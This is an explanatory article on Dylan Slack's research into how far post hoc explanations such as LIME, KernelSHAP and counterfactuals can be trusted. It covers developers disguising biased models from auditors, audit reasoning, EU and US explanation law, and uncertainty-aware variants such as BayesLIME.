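# Dylan Slack on what post hoc explanations of machine learning models can and cannot be trusted for

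## What are post hoc explanations, and what does Slack think they are good for?

Dylan Slack is a machine learning researcher who tested the tools people use to explain what machine learning models do. This work, done from 2019 to 2023, formed the core of Slack's doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Irvine. Slack's advisers were Sameer Singh, who helped invent LIME, one of the best known of those tools, and Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard University. In 2023 Slack joined Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations for AI models. Slack's CV from April 2024, the latest record of Slack's employment, lists research on language models there. Slack's known public statements about explanations all date from 2019 to 2023.

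Post hoc explanations exist because many machine learning models are black boxes. People can see their inputs and outputs, but their workings are hidden or too complex to follow. Suppose a 32-year-old with an income of $75,000 and a credit score of 720 applies for a loan. The bank's model, say an ensemble of a thousand decision trees, returns an approval probability of 40%, and the bank refuses. The loan officer would learn almost nothing from reading a thousand trees. A post hoc explanation is an account of such a prediction that a separate method produces afterwards, without changing the model. One common kind, feature attribution, scores how much income, age and credit score each contributed to the 40%. A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the application, such as a higher income, that would have led to approval.

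### How LIME and KernelSHAP score the features

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. Their idea was that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply close to one case, much as a winding road is nearly straight over a few metres. For the loan applicant the method runs like this:

1. Make a few thousand altered copies of the application, known as perturbations. One has an income of $71,000 and a credit score of 735, another an income of $78,000 and an age of 36.
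2. Send every copy to the bank's model and record the approval probability that comes back.
3. Give each copy a weight according to its closeness to the real application, so that near copies count for a lot and distant ones for almost nothing.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation: a large positive coefficient on income means that, around this applicant, more income goes with a higher chance of approval.

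In symbols, LIME looks for the coefficients $\phi$ that minimise a weighted sum of squared errors:

$$\hat{\phi} = \arg\min_{\phi} \sum_{z \in Z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - \phi^{\top} z\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the real application, $Z$ the set of copies, $f(z)$ the black box's output for a copy, $D$ a distance and $\sigma$ the width of the neighbourhood. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit how many features may appear in the explanation, so that a person can understand it. If a penalty on large coefficients replaces that limit, the problem has an exact solution. Slack's doctoral dissertation, *Robust Interactions with Machine Learning Models* (2023), gives it as $\hat{\phi} = (Z^{\top} W Z + I)^{-1} Z^{\top} W Y$, where $W$ holds the weights and $Y$ the recorded outputs.

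The user has to choose the distance, the width and how to make the copies, and these choices affect the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if the model bends sharply even close to the applicant, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, kept the regression and replaced the weights. Their method, KernelSHAP, makes each copy by keeping some of the applicant's values and filling in the rest from other people's data. If there are $M$ features and a copy $z'$ keeps $|z'|$ of them, its weight is

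$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

The weights no longer reflect how close a copy is to the original. With ten features, a copy that keeps only one of the applicant's values gets the same weight as a copy that keeps nine, and 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five. The copies with the most weight show what a single feature does, either alone or when it is the only one missing.

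The formula gives infinite weight to the copy that keeps nothing and the copy that keeps everything, which forces the fit to pass exactly through both. So if the average approval probability is 60% and our applicant gets 40%, the scores must add up to minus 20 percentage points, perhaps minus 25 for income, minus 3 for age and plus 8 for credit score. Lundberg and Lee proved that this regression, run over all possible copies, recovers the Shapley values. These come from a rule in game theory that gives each player the amount they add to a payoff, averaged over every order in which the players might join. Lundberg and Lee also showed that no other additive scoring meets all three of these conditions: the scores add up to the prediction, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. LIME's weights, which its inventors chose by rule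 of thumb, don't guarantee that the scores meet these conditions.

The guarantee covers only how KernelSHAP divides up a number, and that number depends on what "leaving out" a feature means. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, also notes that KernelSHAP works on any model one can query, but that its correctness depends on how the user evaluates the model with features missing. The usual shortcut treats features as independent, so a copy may combine the applicant's $75,000 with a stranger's credit score, whether or not anyone has that combination. Thirty features already allow over a billion combinations, so in practice users sample a small fraction of them and get an estimate.

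### What a counterfactual explanation minimises

Attributions leave the applicant with an obvious question, namely what to do about it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by Wachter and colleagues, proposed searching for the nearest version of the application that the model would approve. Slack's dissertation writes the quantity to minimise as

$$G(x, x') = \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - 1\bigr)^2 + d(x, x'), \qquad d(x,x') = \sum_q \frac{|x_q - x'_q|}{\mathrm{MAD}_q}$$

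The first term shrinks as the altered application $x'$ approaches certain approval, the second shrinks as $x'$ approaches the original application, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. $\mathrm{MAD}_q$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $q$, a measure of how much people typically differ on it. If incomes typically differ by $20,000, a rise of $1,000 counts as 0.05. If credit scores typically differ by 50 points, a rise of 20 points counts as 0.4. If either change would be enough for approval, the search picks the income change, and the applicant is told "you need to make $1,000 more a year". Adding up absolute differences also favours answers that change only one or two features, and such answers are easier to act on.

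The changes the applicant would have to make are called the recourse, and $d$ is a crude proxy for how hard they would be to make. A data set doesn't show how hard it is for a particular person to earn another $1,000, and Slack says the distance is ad hoc. Age is an even clearer example of the problem because the applicant cannot change it at will. Searches for recourse therefore often vary only the features a person can influence.

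### The couch detector

Slack (2022) argued in *Exposing Shortcomings and Improving the Reliability of Machine Learning Explanations*, the abstract for a seminar at Irvine, that experts in fields such as health care and law must understand and trust a model's predictions before they will adopt it. Slack's fullest statement of how explanations might help is in *Post Hoc Explanations For ML* (Slack, 2022), the slides for a talk at Imperial College London. There, Slack credited LIME and similar methods with needing only black-box access, being easy to use and highly flexible, and helping people understand how a model behaves.

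Query access matters most to outsiders. An auditor who can submit applications to the bank's model and read the results doesn't need its code or parameters, and can run the same procedure on whatever model the bank buys next. The procedure is flexible because the user can set the perturbations, the size of the neighbourhood and the precision. But Slack said on his next slide that the results are highly sensitive to those perturbations, which makes them unstable.

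Slack's slides illustrate the use of post hoc explanations with a toy project. Someone trains a neural network to tell photographs of birds from photographs of dogs, and it does well on the original collection but poorly on other pictures. A post hoc explanation highlights the part of each image that mattered to the prediction, which reveals that the network is a "couch detector." Slack followed this with a case from the news, in which an AI job-interview system used the background of the candidate's image.

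The couch detector is a teaching example with no data behind it, but Ribeiro and colleagues had run a very similar experiment. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then showed ten of its predictions, eight of them right, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

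A second test from the same paper used explanations to repair a classifier. The classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and scored 94% on held-out posts, but LIME's explanations featured words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. On a new set of web pages, split evenly between the two topics, the classifier scored 57.3%, where guessing would score about 50%. A version trained without many such words scored 69.0% on the web pages, though its score on the original posts was lower, at 88.6%.

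In both experiments, the explanation raised a suspicion that could be checked against other evidence. The researchers knew the classifier relied on snow because they had put that pattern in the training data themselves. They could tell that relying on header words was a problem because the classifier failed on pages without them. An auditor can check the loan model in a similar way. If LIME gives age a large coefficient, the auditor can resubmit the application with only the age changed, to 45. If the probability jumps, the model depends on age, however poor the explanation method may be. If the suspicion is wrong, the auditor has only made a few extra queries.

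An explanation that doesn't mention age gives the auditor nothing comparable to check, because it covers only one applicant and similar cases, and often only the few features with the highest scores. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* makes the same point about race. If the nearest counterfactual changes a person's race, the decision about that person depends on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. In the paper's test of a model trained to predict law students' grades, the search proposed changing the race of black students but never that of white students, so anyone who looked only at the explanations for white students would not have seen that the model used race. This can happen without bad intent, but Slack and coauthors later showed that a developer can also build a model so that its explanations hide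 bias.

On the closing slide of his Imperial talk, Slack says that explanations help people work out whether to trust a model. He does not say that they settle the question. In his dissertation, he warns that because people rely on explanations to establish trust, a misleading one could lead them to deploy a faulty model.

### Explanations that improve a language model's answers

Slack also contributed to a project that tested whether explanations could make a model more accurate. *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models* (Krishna, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes work with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, OpenAI models that newer systems have since replaced. At the time, users often improved such a model's answers by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, and improved them further by adding human-written reasoning to each example, a technique called chain-of-thought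 prompting. Writing the reasoning takes work, so the team's method, AMPLIFY, generates a substitute automatically.

The method starts with a small proxy model, such as GPT-2, because computing attributions for a model with 175 billion parameters took too much computation and outsiders had no access to its internals. It then collects questions that the large model gets wrong and keeps those on which the proxy is most confidently wrong. For each question, a feature attribution method finds the words that push the proxy hardest towards the correct answer. The top five go into a stock sentence stating that they are important clues to that answer. The questions, sentences and answers form the prompt.

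Krishna and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, among them spotting sarcasm, judging causes and answering common-sense questions. The average percentages of correct answers were:

| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with answers only | 56.8 | 60.8 |
| Examples with human-written reasoning | 58.0 | 62.9 |
| AMPLIFY | 67.2 | 72.7 |
| AMPLIFY, examples picked at random | 59.3 | 62.0 |
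| AMPLIFY, examples with the most faithful explanations | 64.3 | 69.7 |

A gain of 10 to 12 points over plain examples is large, but it is harder to tell how much of it came from the explanations. When the examples were picked at random, the keywords were still in the prompt, yet most of the advantage disappeared, so much of the gain seems to have come from choosing hard examples. Picking the examples whose explanations were most faithful, meaning that they most accurately reflected what the proxy does, gave worse results than picking the proxy's most confident mistakes. The proxy, GPT-2, also performed poorly, answering only 29.1% of the common-sense questions correctly after extra training. The keywords described what moved GPT-2 towards an answer, so they don't explain why GPT-3.5 gave its answers.

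On school mathematics problems, AMPLIFY reached 27.4%, above the 22.7% for plain examples but well below the 43.5% for human-written reasoning. Krishna and colleagues attributed this shortfall to the several steps such problems require. They also cautioned that AMPLIFY may inherit the known weaknesses of post hoc explanations, such as instability.

In a follow-up, *Self-AMPLIFY*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024) explained the answering model itself instead of a proxy, using open models of up to 7 billion parameters. They also re-ran the original AMPLIFY, which on average beat plain examples by four to five points on Mistral and by about seven on Zephyr, both 7-billion-parameter models. In another comparison, they replaced the keywords with random words from the same text. Over ten runs on Mistral, random words averaged 54.6%, while three genuine methods of choosing keywords averaged between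 57.5% and 57.7%, so the content of an explanation added only about three points.

The three points are enough for someone who wants only accuracy. Bhan and colleagues got their best average results from free-text justifications that the model wrote after being given the correct answer, and they recommended those as the default for accuracy. For users who also need to check that an explanation is faithful, they recommended attribution methods such as KernelSHAP, because researchers have not agreed on how to test free text.

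## Can an explanation show that a model is fair or satisfy a regulator?

Unlike someone debugging their own model, a company under audit may prefer reassuring explanations to accurate ones, and two of Slack's papers deal with that situation. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a developer can deploy a model that discriminates by race or gender while LIME and SHAP attribute its decisions to harmless features. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model can seem to offer two groups equally easy recourse while its owner keeps a much easier route open for one of them.

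Slack and coauthors concluded in their 2020 paper that existing post hoc methods are "not sufficient for ascertaining discriminatory behavior of classifiers in sensitive applications." Explanations can still expose bias, as one of the paper's own results shows. Some of its tests used the COMPAS data, records of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica collected to investigate a commercial risk score. Slack and coauthors started with a model that openly used only race. For one defendant, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 and the other features zero on average, so an auditor would have seen the bias at once. When the model was disguised, LIME gave race a coefficient of 0.0 and an irrelevant feature 0.42.

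### From "no mention of race" to "no use of race"

Suppose an auditor runs LIME on 100 of a bank's loan decisions, and race never appears among the important features. To conclude that the model is fair, the auditor has to reason like this:

1. The explanations do not mention race.
2. If race had changed the model's output on LIME's altered copies of the applications, the explanations would have mentioned it. So race made no difference on the copies.
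3. The model treats real applications the same way it treats the copies. So race makes no difference to real applicants.
4. A model that does not use race does not discriminate by race.

An auditor can reasonably conclude that race made no difference on the copies if LIME made enough copies and the explanation shows enough features. The mistake is to assume that the model treats copies and real applications alike. When Slack and colleagues plotted the COMPAS defendants alongside LIME's copies, the copies fell in visibly different places from the real people. A model can therefore follow one rule for people and another for copies, and LIME's explanation mostly describes the rule for copies.

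The last step also fails, for a reason unrelated to LIME. Slack and colleagues cite legal and technical scholarship by Selbst and Barocas, and by Kroll and coauthors, which found that bias is hard to detect even in a completely transparent model because other features correlate with the protected one. A bank's model might ignore race but rely on postcodes that correlate closely with it. The auditor would then be right that the model does not use race, but could still be wrong about whether it is fair.

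The disguise worked less well against SHAP than against LIME. Across five tests, it kept the sensitive feature out of first place in 67% to 100% of the SHAP explanations for held-out cases. In four of the five tests, an auditor who read a hundred SHAP explanations would probably have found race or gender at the top of several. The absence of race from a large batch of SHAP explanations is somewhat better evidence that a model ignores race than its absence from LIME's, but it is still weak if the bank has a reason to hide something.

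The same worry applies to resubmitting an application with one value changed. A changed decision still proves that the model uses that value, but an unchanged decision may only mean that the model treated the query differently from a genuine application. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly passed laboratory emissions tests for years because their software detected when they were being tested. Researchers discovered the higher emissions by measuring exhaust on the road.

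### Comparing the real decisions

For a loan model, the equivalent of a road test is a count of what happened to real applicants. Say the bank approved 0 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another. The ratio of the approval rates, known as the demographic parity ratio, is

$$\frac{0/100}{40/100} = 0$$

where 1 would mean equal rates. Luck can't plausibly explain the gap. If both groups really had a 20% chance of approval, the probability of no approvals among 100 people would be $0.8^{100}$, or about two in ten billion. The auditor needs only the decisions and each applicant's group, with no altered copies and no explanation method.

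The openly biased models in the 2020 paper had an approval-rate ratio of 0, since they decided by race or gender alone. The versions disguised to fool LIME matched the originals' decisions on every held-out case. Those disguised to fool SHAP matched them on 75% to 91% of cases, depending on the data set. Even if a quarter of the decisions had flipped, evenly across both groups, the approval rates would have been 25% and 75%, a ratio of one third, and anyone with the real decisions and the group labels would have noticed the gap.

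So the experiments support the claim that an auditor should not rely on explanations alone. They do not show that a biased model could pass an audit that also compared outcomes. Slack and colleagues also did not test a mildly biased model, for which the comparison would be less clear and the auditor might rely more on explanations.

Counting approvals can show a gap in approval rates but not its cause, which might be race, a proxy for race or a real difference in ability to repay. The auditor needs further evidence to tell these apart, and explanations can suggest where to look.

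Counterfactual explanations offer the auditor a different comparison, the one that the 2021 paper called into question. The auditor finds the cheapest route to approval for each person the model refused, then compares the average cost between groups. Slack and colleagues call a model "recourse fair" if

$$\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{refused women}}\bigl[d(x, A(x))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{refused men}}\bigl[d(x, A(x))\bigr]\Bigr| \le \tau$$

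Here $A(x)$ is the altered application that the search returns for applicant $x$, $d$ measures the size of the change from $x$ to $A(x)$, and $\tau$ is the largest gap the auditor will tolerate. Women and men stand in for any protected group and its comparison group. In experiments on loan and crime data, models that required similar average changes from both groups could still offer the favoured group recourse with changes up to 20 times smaller after its members' data were slightly altered.

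The formula covers only people whom the model refused. In the example above, it would compare the 100 refused applicants in one group with the 60 in the other and ignore the 40 approvals, so a bank could reject an entire group and still pass. Approval rates might also look equal on the day of the audit even if the model favours one group, because that group's advantage appears only when its members reapply with the right small change. An auditor would have to track which reapplicants succeed to catch this.

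### Does the owner have to know the auditor's method?

In the dissertation, Slack accepts that the work on counterfactuals assumes a dishonest company knows which explanation method the auditor will use, and that an auditor might reasonably keep the method private. But agencies often publish their tests so that the public can hold them to account and companies know how to comply. Slack's example is the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose detailed standard toxicity tests are free to read online. Slack expects that fairness audits may be public in the same way. This is a reasonable guess, though the toxicity tests are only an analogy.

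The 2020 experiments suggest that an auditor would have gained little by keeping the settings of LIME or SHAP secret. When Slack and colleagues varied the width of LIME's neighbourhood and its measure of distance, the disguise worked equally well. It also held up when SHAP used 5 or 15 typical cases, instead of 10, to fill in missing features. Switching methods made more difference: disguises built for LIME did not work against SHAP, though those built for SHAP worked against LIME to varying degrees. An auditor would therefore do well to run both methods and not announce the choice in advance. Slack leaves open whether a disguise built for one counterfactual method would also work against another.

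The other half of the objection, that the company must be dishonest, limits what the papers show about ordinary use. They report no case of a real company doing this and don't estimate how common it might be. Data scientists checking their own loan model have little reason to worry about deliberate disguise, though the explanations may still be wrong for other reasons. The objection is weaker for audits, since auditors exist partly because some companies would cheat.

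### Earlier doubts and later influence

Other researchers had doubted these methods before Slack and coauthors did. According to the 2020 paper, Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) that post hoc explanations can never definitively prove or disprove unfairness. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou found in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2019) that small changes to an input could greatly alter some explanations while the prediction stayed the same. Cynthia Rudin (2019) objected that explanations may be unfaithful to the model, describing correlations instead of its actual computation. Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) warned of "fairwashing", in which a company uses an explanation to rationalise an unfair model's decisions.

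The 2020 paper added a demonstration. Other researchers had manipulated explanations of image classifiers, often by making imperceptible changes to the images. Slack and colleagues changed the model instead of the inputs, using tables of crime and credit data. In their scenario, an auditor can run the standard LIME and SHAP software without the company's help and still get a misleading answer. This made it harder to argue that the only problem was who produced the explanation.

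In the dissertation's closing chapter, Slack judged that the work had already had "meaningful impact", pointing to more than 622 Google Scholar citations for the papers the dissertation covers and to later attempts to make explanations more robust. That is good evidence of influence on researchers, but the chapter names no regulator or company that changed its practice. Slack also extended the doubt to language models, asking whether their explanations satisfy people without reflecting how the model solved the problem.

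### Replace the black box or repair the explanation

Rudin's 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposes replacing such models with ones simple enough for people to read directly. Rudin argued that an explanation matching the black box everywhere would make the black box unnecessary, and that any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. One of Rudin's examples is a short list of rules for predicting whether a Broward County defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It is about as accurate as the COMPAS score.

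An auditor can see without running LIME that these rules use sex. Seeing the rules does not settle whether they are fair, because the number of prior offences may partly reflect where the police make arrests. Rudin's proposal removes the need to infer a model's rules from altered copies of its inputs, but the problem of correlated features remains. The proposal also depends on the company's cooperation, which an outside auditor may have no power to demand. Slack does not go as far as Rudin. The dissertation suggests studying when practitioners should choose simpler models for consequential decisions, even if those models are somewhat less accurate.

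Other researchers have tried to make the explanations harder to fool. In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2023), Zachariah Carmichael and Walter Scheirer checked whether a model's outputs on altered copies look anomalous beside its outputs on similar real cases, which would give an auditor reason to suspect a disguise. Their method detected disguised models on real data and reduced the effect of the disguise on LIME and SHAP. *SHLIME* (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment and tried combinations of LIME and SHAP, some of which were substantially better at exposing the bias. This fits the earlier finding that models disguised against LIME did not mislead SHAP.

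These defences make a known trick harder to use, but a developer who has read about them might still find another. Even a successful defence only shows what the model uses, so the auditor would still have to compare outcomes.

### What the law asks for

The 2020 paper assumes that a company must let customers and regulators query its model, and that they may use explanations to judge whether the model is fit for use. The 2021 paper simulates a similar auditor. These are premises of the experiments, and neither paper shows that regulators approve models this way or that anyone has fooled a regulator.

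Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, whose current wording is on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives people an explicit right to an explanation of some decisions. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that check people's creditworthiness. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right has exceptions and applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Article 86 does not require LIME, SHAP or any other particular method, and it does not treat an explanation as proof of fairness.

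It is less clear when people can start using the right. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the parts of the Act that lawmakers had not postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026. Article 86 is one of them. But Article 86 depends on the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk, and the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, delays those rules until 2 December 2027. The regulation also largely exempts high-risk systems already in use before that date unless their design later changes significantly, with separate rules for public authorities. On this reading, an applicant whom a bank refused in December 2026 probably cannot rely on Article 86 yet, and someone refused in 2028 on the basis of an old, unchanged model may not be able to either.

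Comparing real decisions requires data on race, which companies are often not allowed to process. The amendments also let providers of high-risk systems use such sensitive data if they strictly need it to detect and correct bias and no other data would do. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. Organisations that use the systems, such as banks, may do the same under similar conditions, but this permission does not oblige them to look for bias.

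EU data protection law already provides a related right. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria that a person can demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. This is consistent with Slack's findings, because a counterfactual may tell an applicant something true and useful even though many counterfactuals together can't show that the bank treats everyone fairly.

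The United States has older and more specific rules on refusing credit. Regulation B, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has for decades required lenders to notify applicants of a refusal, generally within 30 days. The lender must state the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can request them. Saying that an applicant missed the qualifying score isn't enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. A lender that copies the top features from LIME into the notice is therefore relying on LIME to be faithful to the lender's model. Even an accurate notice does not show that the lender has complied with the separate ban on discrimination.

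*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), by Sebastian Bordt and colleagues, argues that post hoc explanation methods are unsuitable for meeting the law's transparency goals when the company giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests. The company can choose the explanation that suits it best without building a deceptive model, because different methods and settings can explain the same decision differently.

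A regulator could remove that freedom by prescribing one method and its settings, but doing so would publish what a dishonest developer needs to know to disguise a model. It would be safer to fix the method for the explanations companies give to individuals, while the regulator's own auditors choose their tests privately and compare real decisions.

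## Do uncertainty estimates and robustness checks make explanations trustworthy?

An explanation can mislead people even when nobody has disguised the model. Slack writes in the dissertation that methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP have several fundamental problems "in normal use". They can be unstable, so that two almost identical loan applicants get very different explanations. They can also be inconsistent, because they make their altered copies at random, and a second run on the same applicant with the same settings may give a different explanation. The user also has to choose how many copies to make, with little guidance on how many are enough.

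Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) show in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* how much the number of copies can matter. They used LIME to explain what a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, predicted about one defendant in the COMPAS data. With 100 copies, a misdemeanour charge ranked first among the five listed features, which also included length of stay in jail. With 2,000 copies, being female ranked first, and a felony charge had replaced length of stay. LIME gives only one number for each feature, so someone who stopped at 100 copies would have had no sign that the ranking was still changing.

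### Nearly identical models, different explanations

Explanations can also change because the model does. During an internship at Amazon, Slack worked on a study of this, published as *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021). The team trained pairs of "twin" classifiers with the same pretrained language model, data and training procedure, differing only in the random starting values of the layers added on top. They used four language models (BERT and three relatives) and four collections of text: financial headlines, sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews and short biographies. That made 16 pairs, and the twins agreed on 88% to 98% of the texts.

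For texts on which the twins agreed, the team took the quarter of the words that each explanation ranked highest and measured the overlap, meaning the words on both lists as a percentage of the words on either. For comparison, they did the same with a trained model and an untrained one, whose top layers still held random values. The averages over the 16 cases were:

| Explanation method | Overlap between twins (%) | Overlap between trained and untrained model (%) |
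|---|---|---|
| Vanilla saliency | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56 | 50 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |

The first three methods use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. For these methods, swapping a model for its twin changed the explanation about as much as undoing the training of its top layers. KernelSHAP distinguished trained models from untrained ones much better, but its explanations of the twins still differed. In one example, both twins classified a sentence about a suspense film as positive, but vanilla saliency explained their predictions differently. The two lists of six top words and word fragments shared only "at" and "yarn". One list also included "substance" and "coloring", while the other included "heart" and "suspense".

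Both lists might still be right. A favourable review usually contains several words of praise, and two models can reach the same verdict using different ones. Zafar and colleagues suggest this redundancy as one possible cause. The untrained models also kept their pretrained language component, which may help explain why the gradient methods gave such similar results for them. But a bank that retrains its loan model can't assume that last year's explanations still apply, even if almost all the decisions stay the same.

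The team's second test removed words in order of importance until the prediction changed. On film-review sentences with an untrained BERT classifier, an average of 26% of the words had to be removed using KernelSHAP's ranking, against 49% using a random ranking. Zafar and colleagues count this as a failure because the model had learned nothing about reviews. That seems too harsh, since a faithful method should beat chance even on an untrained model. But the result does mean that a good score on the removal test is no evidence that an explanation reflects what a model learned from its data.

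### How BayesLIME and BayesSHAP work

One response to LIME's changing scores is to report a range for each score. Instead of giving income a score of 0.30, the explanation might give 0.30 with a 95% credible interval from 0.22 to 0.38. Given the data and the assumptions, the score has a 95% probability of lying in that range. Slack introduced this response in a talk with a slide that read "Uncertainty is the Solution!", but on the last slide he claimed only that modelling uncertainty helps with "some challenges".

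Slack and colleagues call the resulting versions of LIME and KernelSHAP BayesLIME and BayesSHAP. Both assume that the black box's output for a copy $z$ is a linear function of the features plus an error:

$$f(z) = \phi^{\top} z + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right)$$

As before, $\phi$ holds the feature scores and $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight of the copy. The error $\epsilon$ is the gap between the linear explanation and the black box, and $\sigma^2$ sets its typical size (it is unrelated to the neighbourhood width in LIME's formula). Dividing by the weight forces the explanation to fit heavily weighted copies more closely than others.

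A Bayesian method also needs priors, which are assumptions about the unknown quantities before any data come in:

$$\phi \mid \sigma^2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \sigma^2 \sim \text{Inv-}\chi^2(n_0, \sigma_0^2)$$

The first prior centres every score on zero and ties its spread to $\sigma^2$, so a small error reduces the uncertainty in the scores. In the second, $\sigma_0^2$ is a guess at the size of the error, and $n_0$ is roughly the number of copies that guess is worth. Slack and colleagues set both to one millionth, so the results depend almost entirely on the copies. Stronger priors can make the intervals less reliable. In a test on images of handwritten digits, one overconfident setting produced 95% intervals that contained the reference score only 72.2% of the time.

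If errors are normally distributed, the most probable scores minimise the weighted squared error plus a penalty on large coefficients. The penalised version of LIME minimises the same quantity, so BayesLIME's interval is centred on LIME's score. With KernelSHAP's weights, the interval is centred on KernelSHAP's score. The Bayesian versions therefore add a range to the usual score without changing it, as long as they use the same perturbed copies of the input.

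The estimates cover uncertainty in the feature scores and in the error term, and using more copies reduces only the first. Suppose that the bank's model is most likely to approve at our applicant's income of $75,000, and that the probability falls equally on either side. The best straight line through that peak is flat, so LIME scores income at about zero. With enough copies, the user gets a very narrow interval around zero, even though income matters a great deal. The uncertainty in the error term stays large, because a straight line fits the peak badly however many copies there are, but a user who looks only at the intervals around the scores will miss this. Slack and colleagues turn this second uncertainty into a measure of quality, the probability density of a zero error, which is higher when the linear model fits well.

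### How many more copies does an explanation need?

The intervals also give the user a way to choose the number of copies. The user makes a small first batch, looks at how well the linear model fits it, and calculates how many more copies would bring the interval down to a chosen size:

$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar{\pi}\,(W/z_\alpha)^2} - S$$

- $G$ is the number of further copies needed.
- $S$ is the number of copies in the first batch.
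- $s^2$ is the average squared error of the linear model on that batch, with each copy's error multiplied by its weight.
- $\bar{\pi}$ is the average weight of those copies.
- $W$ is the precision the user wants.
- $z_\alpha$ is the number of standard deviations that matches the chosen confidence level, 1.96 for 95%.

The 4 comes from a simplifying assumption that each copy keeps or drops each feature on the toss of a fair coin, which gives each feature a variance of 1/4. The variance of a regression coefficient is the variance of the errors divided by the number of cases and by the variance of the feature, so after $N$ copies the variance of a score is about $4s^2/(\bar{\pi}N)$. Setting $W$ equal to $z_\alpha$ standard deviations, solving for $N$ and subtracting the copies already made gives the formula.

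Take a first batch of 200 copies with $s^2 = 0.05$ and $\bar{\pi} = 0.5$. For $W = 0.02$ at 95% confidence,

$$G = \frac{4 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times (0.02/1.96)^2} - 200 \approx 3{,}642$$

For $W = 0.01$, the answer is about 15,166. Halving $W$ quadruples the total number of copies. In Slack and colleagues' derivation, $W$ equals 1.96 standard deviations, which is half the width of the interval, although they call it the width. Someone who wants an interval 0.02 wide therefore has to enter 0.01.

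In a test on 100 images of the digit 4, the intervals were close to the requested size. The number of copies needed ranged across images from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest setting and from 200 to 20,000 at tighter ones. A fixed default will therefore waste queries on some cases and give unreliable scores on others.

### How well did they work?

To check the intervals, Slack and colleagues ran each method with 100 copies and counted how often the 95% interval contained a reference score. Across tables of crime and credit data and two image collections, the intervals contained the score between 87.9% and 98.4% of the time. BayesLIME stayed fairly close to 95% on every dataset. BayesSHAP had the lowest rate on COMPAS, where its intervals missed the score about 12% of the time instead of 5%.

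They then measured stability by making small changes to an input and recording the largest change in the explanation, relative to the size of the change in the input. The Bayesian versions were 53% more stable than the originals on average, though BayesSHAP showed no significant improvement on the German Credit data. The most likely cause is focused sampling, which only the Bayesian versions used. The intervals can't be the cause, since they don't change the scores. Focused sampling fits an explanation to a first batch of altered copies of the input, then generates more copies and favours those whose outputs the explanation predicts with least certainty when choosing which to send to the black box. On photographs of French bulldogs, the measure of quality settled within a couple of hundred queries with focused sampling, but took more than 1,000 with random sampling.

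Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, tested consistency instead, by explaining the same case repeatedly and comparing the top five features. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, BayesLIME scored 0.770 on COMPAS and LIME scored 0.772. BayesLIME did slightly worse than LIME on two of the other three tables and somewhat better on both image collections. With 500 queries, BayesLIME took 14.6 seconds per COMPAS explanation and LIME took 0.11 seconds, so nearly all of BayesLIME's time went into choosing copies. That could be worthwhile for a model that is slow to query, but makes little sense for a random forest.

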